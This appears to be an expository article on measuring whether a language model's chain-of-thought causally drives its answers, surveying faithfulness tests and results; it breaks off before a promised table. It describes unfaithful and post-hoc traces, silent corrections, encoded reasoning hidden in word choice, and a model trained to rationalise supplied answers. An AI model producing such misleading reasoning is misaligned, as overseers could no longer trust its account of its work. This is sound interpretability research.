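# Testing whether a neural network's stated reasoning causes its answer

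## Faithful and plausible explanations

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs the network on many examples and adjusts each weight to reduce the error. The network's first layer turns the input into lists of numbers, each later layer computes new lists from earlier ones, and the last produces the output. The numbers the network computes internally, at a given layer and position in the text, are its activations. Anyone who runs the network can print them, but knowing what they mean is much harder because ordinary training doesn't tie activations to named concepts.

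A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To produce a reply, a program picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the whole longer text. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) writes this as $S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$, where $S_k$ is the text so far, $M$ is the model and $\oplus$ means "append". Nothing else passes from one run to the next. (Real systems keep old activations to save time, but a fresh run on the same text would reproduce them.) The paper compares this to a person with a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word each time. This person would soon start writing down intermediate results.

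Language models can be prompted or trained to write intermediate steps before their final answer. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In a typical example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is 13 cm by the Pythagorean theorem, then writes out the sum of the three sides and answers 30 cm.

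The trace may not be an accurate account of how the model got to 30. Levy and colleagues use arithmetic to show why. A program can compute the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems, by repeatedly adding the next number to a list: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It needs the first five to get 42, but the list doesn't contain the rule, which is to multiply pairs of earlier numbers and add up the products. A different program could store every number with ten added (11, 11, 12, 15, 24), subtract ten whenever it uses one, and still answer 42. Someone who read that list literally would be wrong about every entry. So a trace can be necessary to the answer and still omit most of the computation, or use a code that its English meaning doesn't reveal. This is only an argument about what is possible; experiments are needed to find out how far real traces diverge from the computation.

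### Two different virtues

Reasoning traces are one of several kinds of explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) surveys the main ones. Suppose a network labels film reviews as positive or negative, and its input is "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", an example from *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026). A highlight explanation, or heat map, scores each word by how much it mattered, perhaps high for "gorgeous" and low for "a". A substitute model imitates the network on this input and similar ones, using a formula or list of rules simple enough to read in full. A free-text explanation might be the sentence "the reviewer admires the film". If the network writes that sentence after the label, the sentence can't have influenced the label. A reasoning trace could have influenced the answer, because it comes first and forms part of the input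 that produces the answer.

The usual terms for judging all of these come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about natural language processing. In it, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept conflating faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the process that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, they describe a system in which a separate component is trained to write explanations that resemble human ones. Nothing in that training ties its explanations to the computation behind the decision.

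Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the harm with recidivism prediction. A judge sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the program made the forecast. Suppose the explanation cites earlier convictions when the forecast actually depended on the defendant's postcode. If it is convincing, it gives the judge a false reason to act on, in a setting where the reason carries legal weight, whereas a clumsy explanation might have made the judge cautious. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination.

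The habit they objected to persists. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on reasoning traces from April 2024 to June 2025. In 217 of them, the method or the safety argument depended on the trace being a true account of the model's internal computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

Better user performance is evidence that explanations are useful, but not that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system to show this. It answers questions about a text and displays a heat map over the words. The heat map highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking heat maps and discount the silly ones, and they make better decisions with the system than without it. Yet every heat map is false, since what it marks as important was chosen at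 random. The example is deliberately extreme, but the same thing happens in milder form whenever explanations look a little better when the system is right.

### Keeping people out of the evaluation

Jacovi and Goldberg go further and exclude human judgement of an explanation's quality from faithfulness evaluation altogether. People can't tell whether an explanation matches the computation, they argue, because anyone who understood the computation that well wouldn't need the explanation. What people can report is whether it sounds right, and that is plausibility again. (Whether a language model could do the judging instead is a separate empirical question.)

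They also exclude gold labels, the answers or highlights that human annotators have marked as correct. An explanation method has to work on a network's mistakes as well as its successes. If a network labels our glowing review negative because of the word "seductive", then "seductive" is the faithful highlight. An annotator who marked the reasons for a positive label would count it as an error, because annotators mark what the network should have relied on.

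Later measurements fit this. Basu and Chakraborty compared two scores for highlights on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another: overlap with the words that human annotators had marked, and performance on a faithfulness test described below. In each of three language models, the correlation was between -0.04 and 0.04. With about 400 examples per model, they could easily have missed a correlation weaker than 0.14, so a slight link may exist. Even so, a benchmark of human agreement cannot replace a test of faithfulness.

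Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 graduates reasoning traces that two models had written for school arithmetic problems. Each question marked a target sentence and asked which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would make the model write something different in the target's place. The researchers had found the correct answers by removing each sentence and rerunning the model. Participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and nobody scored above 48 per cent. On the half of the questions where most participants agreed, the popular choice was right only 40 per cent of the time.

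Some of that failure may come from how the experiment defines influence. In the paper's illustration, the target is "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the influential sentence is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Without that sentence, the model begins by planning what to find. A reader could follow the arithmetic and still miss the sentence's influence. But this illustrates Jacovi and Goldberg's point that people look for the step that ought to matter, when the model's next sentence may depend on something else.

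Jacovi and Goldberg last question the "inherently interpretable" model, whose design supposedly makes its workings plain without a separate explanation. They treat this as a claim to be verified by the same tests as any other explanation. Barez and colleagues list such models among the promising directions for research. They point to networks trained with most weights at zero, in which researchers can more easily isolate the small set of connections behind a behaviour. These networks perform worse than ordinary ones of the same size, though, and Barez and colleagues accept that even a network with readable internals might produce an unfaithful trace.

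### The assumptions behind the tests

If people can't judge faithfulness, it has to be tested another way, but nobody had defined precisely what a model's "reasoning process" is or how to compare two of them. Jacovi and Goldberg examined the tests that researchers were already using and found that each relied on one of three assumptions. They report these assumptions as the field's working definitions, but say they do not necessarily endorse them and leave the debate over their merit to others.

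The *model assumption* holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, an explanation method fails if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same decisions. An explanation that is itself a working model, such as a list of rules, also fails if its decisions differ from those of the network it explains. Its fidelity is the share of decisions on which the two agree. For explanations that can't be run, in 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed forward simulation, in which people try to predict the model's decision from the input and the explanation alone. The score depends on whether their predictions match the model's decisions, not on whether they like the explanation.

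In the current version of forward simulation, language models make the predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations from every model tested helped other models predict its behaviour, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Reasoning traces supported the same conclusion. These results are good evidence that explanations carry information about what a model will do. They are weaker evidence about how the model does it, because the method relies on the assumption that models giving the same answers reach them in the same way. That assumption is false if taken literally, since the two Catalan programs give identical answers by different internal steps.

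Under the *prediction assumption*, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. To test an explanation method against this assumption, researchers look for two nearly identical inputs that get nearly identical outputs but different explanations. One such pair counts against the method, but finding none proves little, however many pairs are tested, because the next pair might fail. To create similar inputs, researchers have added a constant shift or made small random changes. The test suits images better than text because a pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a word like "gorgeous" can't be changed slightly in the same sense.

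Heat maps depend on the *linearity assumption*, which says that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. If so, a heat map amounts to a prediction about what happens when words disappear. Erasure tests this by deleting the highest-scoring words, which should change the decision, or the lowest-scoring ones, which should not. Two measures put a number on it. Write $f(x)$ for the network's confidence in its original decision on the input $x$, and $r$ for the highlighted words:

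- Comprehensiveness is $f(x) - f(x \text{ without } r)$, the confidence lost when the highlighted words go. A large value favours the explanation.
- Sufficiency is $f(x) - f(r)$, the confidence lost when only the highlighted words stay. Here a small value is the good result.

The assumption that words contribute independently is the weakest part. In "not bad", the effect of "bad" depends on "not". If a review contains two words that would each suffice for a positive label, deleting either one alone doesn't change the label, so erasure wrongly implies that neither matters.

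Deleting words also leaves text unlike the network's training data, so a drop in confidence may reflect the damage to the text rather than the importance of the words. Basu and Chakraborty's test addresses this by comparing the highlighted words with 50 random sets of the same size. In their worked example, the network classifies a review of a "gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with 0.78 confidence, and with 0.72 confidence when it sees only "gorgeous" and "seductive". The second figure is higher than the confidence for 46 of the 50 random sets. Replacing the other words with words from other reviews, instead of deleting them, lowers the confidence to 0.61, which is higher than for only 34 of the random sets.

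The gap also appears in real tests. For one Llama 3.2 model on the sentence task, highlights based on attention beat random words 86 per cent of the time under deletion but only 43 per cent under replacement. The same highlights for the same model therefore counted as faithful under one test and worse than chance under the other. In 18 of 56 deletion tests on English text, the explanation did worse than random words, which comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores alone would not reveal.

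### The dispute over attention weights

Attention is a component that gives each item in the input a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted sum of the items' internal representations. For years researchers displayed these weights as heat maps and treated them as a built-in explanation. In 2019, researchers applied all three kinds of test to this practice.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, took a negative film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". Their network put heavy attention weight on "waste" and gave the review a score of 0.01, near the bottom of the scale. With the rest of the network fixed, they found a very different set of weights that favoured "was" and gave the same score. Shuffling the weights at random moved the score by a median of 0.006. Across their datasets, the weights also agreed poorly with other measures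 of a word's importance. For film reviews, the rank correlation with a gradient measure (how much the output shifts when a word's input changes slightly) averaged 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, it was about 0.65. They guess, convincingly, that the more complex network's representation at "waste" already contains information from the surrounding words, so a weight on that position isn't a weight on the word itself.

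Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied erasure at the attention layer, which is a less demanding test. In networks that attended to whole sentences, they removed the sentence with the highest weight and, separately, a sentence picked at random. In 84 to 90 per cent of test documents, neither removal changed the decision. Removing the top sentence usually affected the output more than removing the random one, however, and they concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. They also noted that evidence for a decision may be spread over several sentences, a situation in which erasure misleads.

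Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Their main objection was that Jain and Wallace had treated the weights as if they could be set independently of the rest of the network. In a real network, a trained component computes the weights, and it might never produce the odd set that favours "was". Because the network reduces about 179 words per review to one number, it is unsurprising that other weights can yield the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete rival networks to match the original's outputs while making their attention as different as possible. This worked, but the rivals' weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. They then used each set of weights to guide a simple network that saw words without context. On film reviews, the original weights gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of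 1) of 0.905, equal weights gave 0.863, and the rival's weights gave 0.700. This showed that the trained weights contained information about which words matter. They also found that on some of the disputed datasets a network with equal weights did almost as well as one with trained attention, and remarked that attention is not an explanation when the task doesn't need it.

The critics had the stronger case on faithfulness. Even Wiegreffe and Pinter, who defended attention weights as plausible explanations, concluded that the existence of rivals should make people cautious about treating the weights as the one true account of a decision. But each result depended on an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg place Jain and Wallace's search under the prediction assumption and Wiegreffe and Pinter's rivals under the model assumption. Serrano and Smith's deletions fall under the linearity assumption.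 Anyone who rejected an assumption could dismiss the result that depended on it, which helps explain why the debate continued. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

Those experiments used recurrent and other older networks, but researchers have since studied the question in language models. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) forced small language models to put 16 to 24 per cent more attention on words such as articles and prepositions. Earlier work had suggested that these words help a model use its context. The predictions of two models barely changed. A third showed signs of harm, and a fourth showed mixed effects that roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only over short distances, so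 the lack of an effect over longer distances is less certain.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg saw a pattern in disputes like this one: someone proposes an explanation method, someone else finds a case where it fails, and researchers label the method unfaithful. They expected this to continue indefinitely. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information, and by the pigeonhole principle (with more pigeons than holes, some must share) there will be inputs where the explanation doesn't match the computation. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and thought that another proof that a method falls short of this standard teaches very little.

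The argument does not quite follow, because an explanation can leave things out and still be accurate, as a map without contour lines can show every road correctly. Barez and colleagues rely on this distinction when they define faithfulness in terms of causes, so that a reasoning trace need not mention every internal computation. Still, the prediction has held up well in practice, because networks are irregular enough that a determined search tends to find a case where an explanation fails.

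Jacovi and Goldberg instead wanted a way to say that an explanation is faithful enough to use. They suggested looking for degrees of faithfulness across models and tasks, or across inputs. A method might reliably explain a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews but not one that answers questions. Or it might be reliable only for some inputs, so that a user could trust its explanation of one decision, or of a cluster of similar ones, without trusting the method everywhere.

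Basu and Chakraborty's results support the first suggestion. Under deletion, attention highlights for a Qwen 2.5 model beat random words 95 per cent of the time on long film reviews and 68 per cent on short ones. On the sentence task, the same model scored about 77 per cent whichever way they removed the words, which makes that figure easier to believe. The Llama model's score halved when the removal method changed, which makes it hard to assign a single grade. Jacovi and Goldberg left it to the field to define such a grade exactly, and this remains a challenge. When Sun trained models to do better on one faithfulness measure for reasoning traces, their scores on the others did not reliably improve.

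## Stating what it means for a step to drive the answer

Grading a reasoning trace requires a claim about it that could turn out to be false. In the example of the triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, the model gave the hypotenuse as 13 cm and answered 30 cm. The transcript alone can't disprove the claim that the model answered 30 because it had worked out that the hypotenuse was 13. The claim becomes testable once it implies what the model would have answered if the line about the hypotenuse had been different.

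Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this idea of causation to David Hume and gives the version that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1973, in which an event E causally depends on C if E would happen when C happens and would not happen when C doesn't. Outside a computer, researchers often can't go back and remove C. Mueller points out that this is unusually easy with neural networks, because researchers control every part of the computation and can rerun it with one thing changed.

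### Changing 13 to 14

An intervention sets one part of a system to a chosen value while the rest runs as usual. In the triangle example, a researcher changes the stated hypotenuse from 13 to 14, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue writing. The researcher deletes the later lines because they contain the old sum, which the model could copy. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses this form of the test.

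A model that uses the stated hypotenuse should now answer 31, since 5 + 12 + 14 = 31, while one that ignores it should still answer 30. If the model answers 47 or produces nonsense, the edit has disturbed the model, but we have no evidence that the model treated the number as a side length.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) call this strict criterion flip-to-target in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* An intervention succeeds only if the answer changes to the one value the researchers predicted in advance. Earlier experiments often measured how much a model's performance dropped after researchers altered its reasoning. A drop shows that the reasoning matters somehow, but not that the answer depends on the content of a particular step.

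The stricter criterion can change the result a good deal. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines a model that does its intermediate reasoning in lists of numbers instead of words. The researchers replaced one of these internal states with the state from a different problem. At the earliest position, the swap changed the answer in 98.7 per cent of cases and changed it to the other problem's answer in 90.1 per cent. Two positions later, the figures were 91.0 and 71.5 per cent, so about a fifth of the swaps there changed the answer to something other than the other problem's answer.

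Flip-to-target also needs questions with many possible answers. On a yes/no question, every change is a change to the target. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) encountered this problem in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* when they pushed models' activations in random directions as a control. With stronger pushes, the share of changed answers levelled off at around half, which is what guessing between two options would produce.

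An answer of 30 shows that the model didn't rely on the false 14, but it doesn't rule out that the model relied on the true 13 in the original run. The edited trace has 14 right after a calculation that gives 13, and a competent model may detect the mismatch. Cox and colleagues observe that when a model can produce the right answer, its developers would perhaps prefer that it give that answer despite a planted mistake, even though doing so departs from the written reasoning.

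It also matters whether the model corrects the mistake openly. If it writes "wait, the square root of 169 is 13", the trace still describes what happened. Barez and colleagues describe a silent correction, in which a model gives the hypotenuse as 16 and a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13". Anyone who followed those steps literally would get a different answer from the model's.

An open correction has the same structure as a puzzle that Mueller retells. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, yet nobody would say that the hiker survived because of the boulder. Likewise, the answer 30 depends on the correction and the correction depends on the mistake, but the answer doesn't depend on the mistake. Researchers therefore have to test each step's effect on the final answer directly,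 rather than test each link between neighbouring steps and multiply the results.

### Two paths from question to answer

A small graph shows what the intervention is meant to isolate:

```
question ───> trace ───> answer
    │                      ▲
    └──────────────────────┘
```

An arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first, with everything else held fixed, can change the second. Any language model could have all three arrows, because it answers from text that contains both the question and the trace. The question's direct effect on the answer is its influence along the lower arrow, and its indirect effect is its influence through the trace.

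Replacing the trace by hand cuts the arrow leading into it, since the text no longer comes from the question. This is usually written $do(T=t)$, where $T$ is the trace and $t$ is the text the researcher puts there. $P(A=30 \mid do(T=t))$ is how often the answer is 30 when the researcher inserts $t$. It can differ from $P(A=30 \mid T=t)$, which is how often the answer is 30 when the model writes $t$ itself. The second probability could be high even if the trace had no effect on the answer, because the question that produced the 13 may also have produced the 30.

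Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, used such interventions to sort models into four types. In a causal chain, only the trace affects the answer. In a common-cause graph, the instruction affects the trace and the answer separately, so the trace explains an answer the model would have given anyway. In a full connection, the instruction and the trace both affect the answer, and in isolation neither does.

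The causal graph for GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, differed between tasks. On addition of long numbers, corrupting the model's written steps lowered accuracy only from 78.2 to 76.4 per cent, but adding a remark to the instruction such as "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong number lowered it to 22.8 per cent. On school maths problems, corrupting the steps lowered accuracy from 74.2 to 1.8 per cent, and the biasing remark had no effect.

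Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) followed up in *Correlation or Causation* by comparing GPT-4 with DeepSeek-R1, a model trained by rewarding answers that a program could check. With corrupted steps, GPT-4 still scored 99.4 per cent on addition, but DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell to 27.8 per cent. They conclude that this kind of training moves models closer to the causal chain.

The accuracy figures are more informative than the labels. Fu and colleagues draw an arrow only when an effect is statistically significant, which depends partly on the number of test questions. They drew no arrow when GPT-4's accuracy fell by almost five points on one logic task, but drew one when DeepSeek-R1's fell by 1.8 points on addition. Both papers also changed the wording around the question but not the question itself. In the triangle example, that would mean adding a misleading remark but keeping the 5 and the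 12. A model could then be labeled a causal chain even if it computes part of its answer directly from those two numbers.

### Why watching the model isn't enough

Suppose one model writes out the steps, reads the 13 from its own trace and adds the three sides. A second model computes $5 + 12 + \sqrt{5^2 + 12^2}$ internally from the question and writes the same steps without using them. Both could produce the same text and the same answer for every right triangle, so testing more triangles would not distinguish them. Like the two Catalan programs, they are a counterexample to the model assumption. Changing 13 to 14 in the trace does distinguish them, because the first model then answers 31 and the second still answers 30.

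Researchers have deliberately built something close to the second model. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes adding the correct answer to each training question, along with a request for "plausible reasoning" to support it. The model was trained on the same reasoning traces as a normal model, but the traces played a different role because the answer was available before the reasoning began.

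Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Position*, that many failures of language models are difficult or impossible to detect in single responses. They treat the faithfulness of a trace as a relation between a model's answers to two versions of a question, where the second version changes a factor that the trace described as decisive.

### Four requirements, or three

Barez and colleagues break faithfulness down into four requirements:

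- Causal relevance is about individual steps. If someone can replace a step with its negation ("the hypotenuse is not 13") and the answer stays the same, the step is irrelevant.
- Causal dependence is about the conclusion, which has to come from the stated reasoning and not from an ulterior motive. In their example, the question includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model copies 32 into its last step and answers 32, without mentioning where it got the number.
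- Completeness means that the trace discloses every critical cause of the answer.
- Soundness means that the steps meet the standards of good reasoning, such as logical correctness or consistency with the law.

Soundness doesn't belong on this list. Suppose a model is finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs 5 and 12, and wrongly calculates the hypotenuse as the sum of the legs. It writes 5 + 12 = 17, adds the three sides and answers 34. If a researcher changes the 17 to 18, it answers 35. The reasoning is wrong, but the report of it may be accurate, which would help someone find the error. Requiring soundness would rule out faithful explanations of most mistakes.

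Barez and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a faithful explanation must be sound. They write that soundness isn't a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but they then call all four requirements jointly necessary. They list silent correction as a violation of soundness, but completeness already covers it, because the trace omits the correction. Their short summary is better. There they call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. They also want soundness because it makes a model's reasoning more useful to people, which is reasonable, but that is a goal for how models reason, not for how they report their reasoning.

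*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) has a similar problem. It counts a trace as unfaithful if its steps contain gaps or contradictions. A contradiction often suggests that the trace omits something, but it can also be an accurate record of an inconsistent computation.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Other researchers start from the graph. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, require that information reach the answer through the trace and not by the direct path. With $Q$ for the question, $T$ for the trace and $A$ for the answer, they set three conditions:

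- The trace is sufficient if $H(A \mid T)$ is low. $H$ is entropy, here the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the trace.
- It is complete if $I(Q; A \mid T) \approx 0$. $I$ is mutual information, here how much the question adds to what the trace already reveals about the answer.
- It is necessary if $A$ depends causally on $T$, so that changing the trace changes the answer.

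Sufficiency, necessity and completeness don't imply one another. The triangle trace is sufficient, because anyone who reads "5 + 12 + 13" can supply the 30, but a model that computes the answer directly from the question doesn't need it. A trace can be necessary and still leave out a hint that influenced the result. If a model answers 30 to everything, the question adds no information about the answer, so even an empty trace counts as complete. Only necessity is defined by an intervention, so reading transcripts can't establish it.

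Sufficiency also has a causal version. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) considers cases where a different trace led to a wrong answer, and defines sufficiency as the probability that imposing the good trace would have produced the right answer. A perfect worked solution can make an outside reader certain of the answer without being causally sufficient, because a model that ignores its trace would still make the same mistake.

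Bao and colleagues had already found an example of this gap. When they gave GPT-3.5 correct worked solutions to school maths problems, its accuracy rose from 74.2 to 100 per cent. Correct solutions didn't raise its accuracy on the addition problems (78.2 per cent before, 76.8 after), although each one contained everything needed for the answer.

Necessity is hard to measure even with full access to a model. Jia and colleagues compared two models' answer probabilities with and without access to their traces, expecting a larger shift in the more faithful model. They considered one model more faithful because its traces more often included an admission that it had followed a hint (89.4 per cent against 54.3). However, the measure ranked the other model higher. They attribute this to a bias in the measure, but their criterion for faithfulness may also be at fault. A trace can include such an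 admission and still be unnecessary, since the model could read the hint in the question again.

### When two routes lead to 30

Now suppose a model gets its answer both by adding the three sides in its trace and by remembering that a triangle with legs of 5 and 12 has a perimeter of 30. If a researcher deletes the line with the 13, the model still answers 30 from memory. The deletion test gives the same result as it would for a model that never used the line.

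Erasure has the same flaw when a film review contains two words that would each suffice for the label. Philosophers knew about this flaw long before language models existed. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle breaks. Either rock alone would have broken it, so by the simple test neither rock caused the break. Such cases are called overdetermination, which *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes as involving "causes that fail to be necessary for the effects they contribute to". Lewis accepted that dependence is enough for causation but not required for it.

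Preemption is a variant in which Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have had the same effect if hers had missed. Researchers have found this in language models, where some components take over when others are removed. Mueller adds that nobody had yet demonstrated the simultaneous kind in large language models. Causes in a network usually add up, so removing one tends to lower the model's confidence a little even if the answer stays the same. It is therefore worth recording the probability the model assigns to 30 as well as the answer itself.

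Barez and colleagues also discuss redundancy, but draw too strong a conclusion from it. In their example, deleting "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace about the square root of 144 leaves the answer at 12, so they count the step as not causally relevant. But the deletion can't show whether the model didn't use the step or used it and also had another way to reach 12.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its step-removal test and tries to put a limit on it. It argues that if a model has $k$ redundant routes, at most $1/k$ of its steps should be necessary. One model changed its answer after 37 per cent of removals, which would allow about three routes, and DeepSeek-R1 did so after 91 per cent on school maths, which would allow only one. But the limit is of little use for low scores, because two routes that each suffice can bring the share of necessary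 steps down to zero. A score near zero therefore fits both a trace that doesn't affect the answer and a model with a single backup route.

Mueller recommends removing causes in combination, and also adding them. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because a trace of six steps has 63 sets of steps to try and each extra step roughly doubles the number. Adding a cause takes fewer tests. Writing in a 14 makes the two routes disagree, and if the model then answers 31, the route through the trace must work, even though deleting the 13 showed no effect.

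Experiments by Cox and colleagues show that this result also has a limit. They tested five small models on four tasks, each with two possible answers. When they replaced the trace with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20 per cent of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with a trace arguing for the wrong answer, all five models switched more than half the time on a task about spotting anachronisms, where written reasoning did least to improve accuracy. The models followed the wrong trace even though they didn't need a trace to answer. So an answer of 31 shows that the trace can determine the answer, but not that it did so in the original run. An experiment that both deletes and alters the step comes closer to establishing whether it did.

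### A working step in a misleading trace

A step can pass every test so far and still be part of an unfaithful trace. A model might recognize 5, 12 and 13 as a familiar set of sides, write $5^2 + 12^2 = 169$ without using it, fill in 13 from memory, and then add the 13 it has written to the other two sides. Changing 13 to 14 changes the answer from 30 to 31, as it should. But if a researcher changes the earlier 169 to 196, whose square root is 14, and cuts the trace there, the model still writes 13 and answers 30. The written hypotenuse drives the answer, but the trace gives a false account of how the model got it.

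Barez and colleagues distinguish a causal trace, whose steps affect the answer, from a faithful one, which must also include every other important pathway to the answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) similarly cautions that selecting examples in which a model relies on its trace makes empty rationalisation less likely but doesn't show that the model uses only the trace.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to calling every omission unfaithful, because a short text has to compress a computation spread across a whole network. They suggest that, for practical purposes, a trace has enough detail if it would pass forward simulation. By that standard, leaving out the recalled set of sides doesn't matter for this triangle. It would matter for legs of 5 and 11, because a reader would expect the Pythagorean theorem to work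 but the model has no set of sides to recall.

### Reasoning written after the answer

Conversely, a trace can accurately describe the model's computation without affecting the answer. A model might square the legs, add the squares, take the root and sum the sides internally before writing anything, then write down exactly those steps. Changing the written 13 to 14 would then have no effect on its answer.

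Models often seem to have an answer early. Cox and colleagues tried to predict the final answer from activations just before the trace began. They measured how often their predictions ranked a case ending in "yes" above one ending in "no", where 0.5 is chance. On three of the four tasks, most scores were above 0.9. On logical deduction, where writing out the steps usually helped most, the scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

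Researchers disagree about whether reasoning is unfaithful when the model has already settled on its answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* treats reasoning constructed to justify a predetermined answer as unfaithful by definition. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, a 2023 paper that shaped much of the later testing, is more cautious, saying that if the reasoning doesn't change the answer, there is "no strong reason to believe" that it is faithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning was more common when a model's initial belief was weak, while answers that stayed the same with or without a reasoning trace were mostly ones the model believed strongly. If reasoning produced after the answer is settled were always unfaithful, unfaithful reasoning and unchanged answers should have occurred together.

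The careful position is right, because "the answer depends on the reasoning" can mean that the answer depends on the written text or that it depends on the computation the text describes. *SIFT* (2026) uses the second meaning when it defines a faithful trace as one that describes the computation that causally produced the answer. Under that definition, the idle but accurate trace is faithful, but editing its text could not show this. A researcher would have to find where the model represents the hypotenuse, change that value to 14 and see whether the answer becomes 31.

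## Cutting, corrupting and rewording the written reasoning

Most tests of reasoning traces start by editing the trace's text, because this needs no access to the model's activations. Tamera Lanham and colleagues, nearly all at the AI company Anthropic, set out four such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*. Each checks for one way a trace could be unfaithful, so a model that passes has avoided that failure, but its trace may still be unfaithful in other ways.

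### The four tests

**Early answering** tests for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes when its answer is already settled. The researchers delete everything after a chosen sentence of the trace and ask for the answer without further reasoning. They do this at every sentence, starting from an empty trace, and record how often the answer matches the one the model gave after its full trace. If a model answers 30 before it has written anything about the hypotenuse, the rest of the trace probably didn't decide the answer.

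**Adding mistakes** tests for the same failure. A second model rewrites one sentence of the trace to contain an error. The researchers delete everything after that sentence, and the original model writes the rest of the trace and answers. They again record how often the answer stays the same. In the paper's example, 30 per cent of a fictional people own a television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The original trace multiplies the two to get 7.2 per cent. When the edit changed 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 per cent, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent, although the correct option, 7.2, was slightly nearer to 6. The edit changed the answer, but not to a predictable value, so flip-to-target would count this as a failure.

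**Paraphrasing** tests for encoded reasoning, where the useful information is in the word choice or punctuation rather than the ordinary meaning. A second model, which can't see the question, rewords the beginning of the trace. The original model then writes the rest and answers. If its accuracy doesn't drop, the exact wording probably wasn't carrying hidden information. The researchers reword only the beginning because the last sentences of a trace usually state the answer, which the model could simply copy.

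The **filler token** test replaces the entire trace with dots, and the model answers without writing any more reasoning. A trace might help even if its words are irrelevant, because longer text gives a network more positions at which to compute. The researchers measure accuracy as they vary the number of dots, up to the length of the longest trace they collected for the question. If the dots don't help, extra computation alone can't explain the benefit of the trace.

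### Area over the curve

For early answering, Lanham and colleagues plot the share of matching answers against the proportion of the trace that the model has seen. They summarise the results as the area between this curve and the 100 per cent line. For inserted mistakes, they plot the share of matching answers against the proportion of the trace that comes before the error.

Suppose that, for traces of four sentences, the early answer matches the final one in 40, 50, 70, 90 and 100 per cent of cases after zero, one, two, three and four sentences. The distances from the top of the graph are 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Joining the points with straight lines gives an average distance for each quarter of the trace, and the area is

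$$0.25 \times (0.55 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.05) = 0.30.$$

The researchers calculate this score separately for each trace length, then average the results, weighting each length by how common it is. If three quarters of the traces have four sentences and score 0.30, and the rest have six and score 0.50, the task scores 0.35. A score of 0 means the edits never changed the answer.

### What the tests found in 2023

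The main experiments used one model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on eight multiple-choice tasks. The model wrote 100 traces for each question, averaging four sentences per trace. The table gives the two area scores and the model's accuracy, in per cent, with and without a trace.

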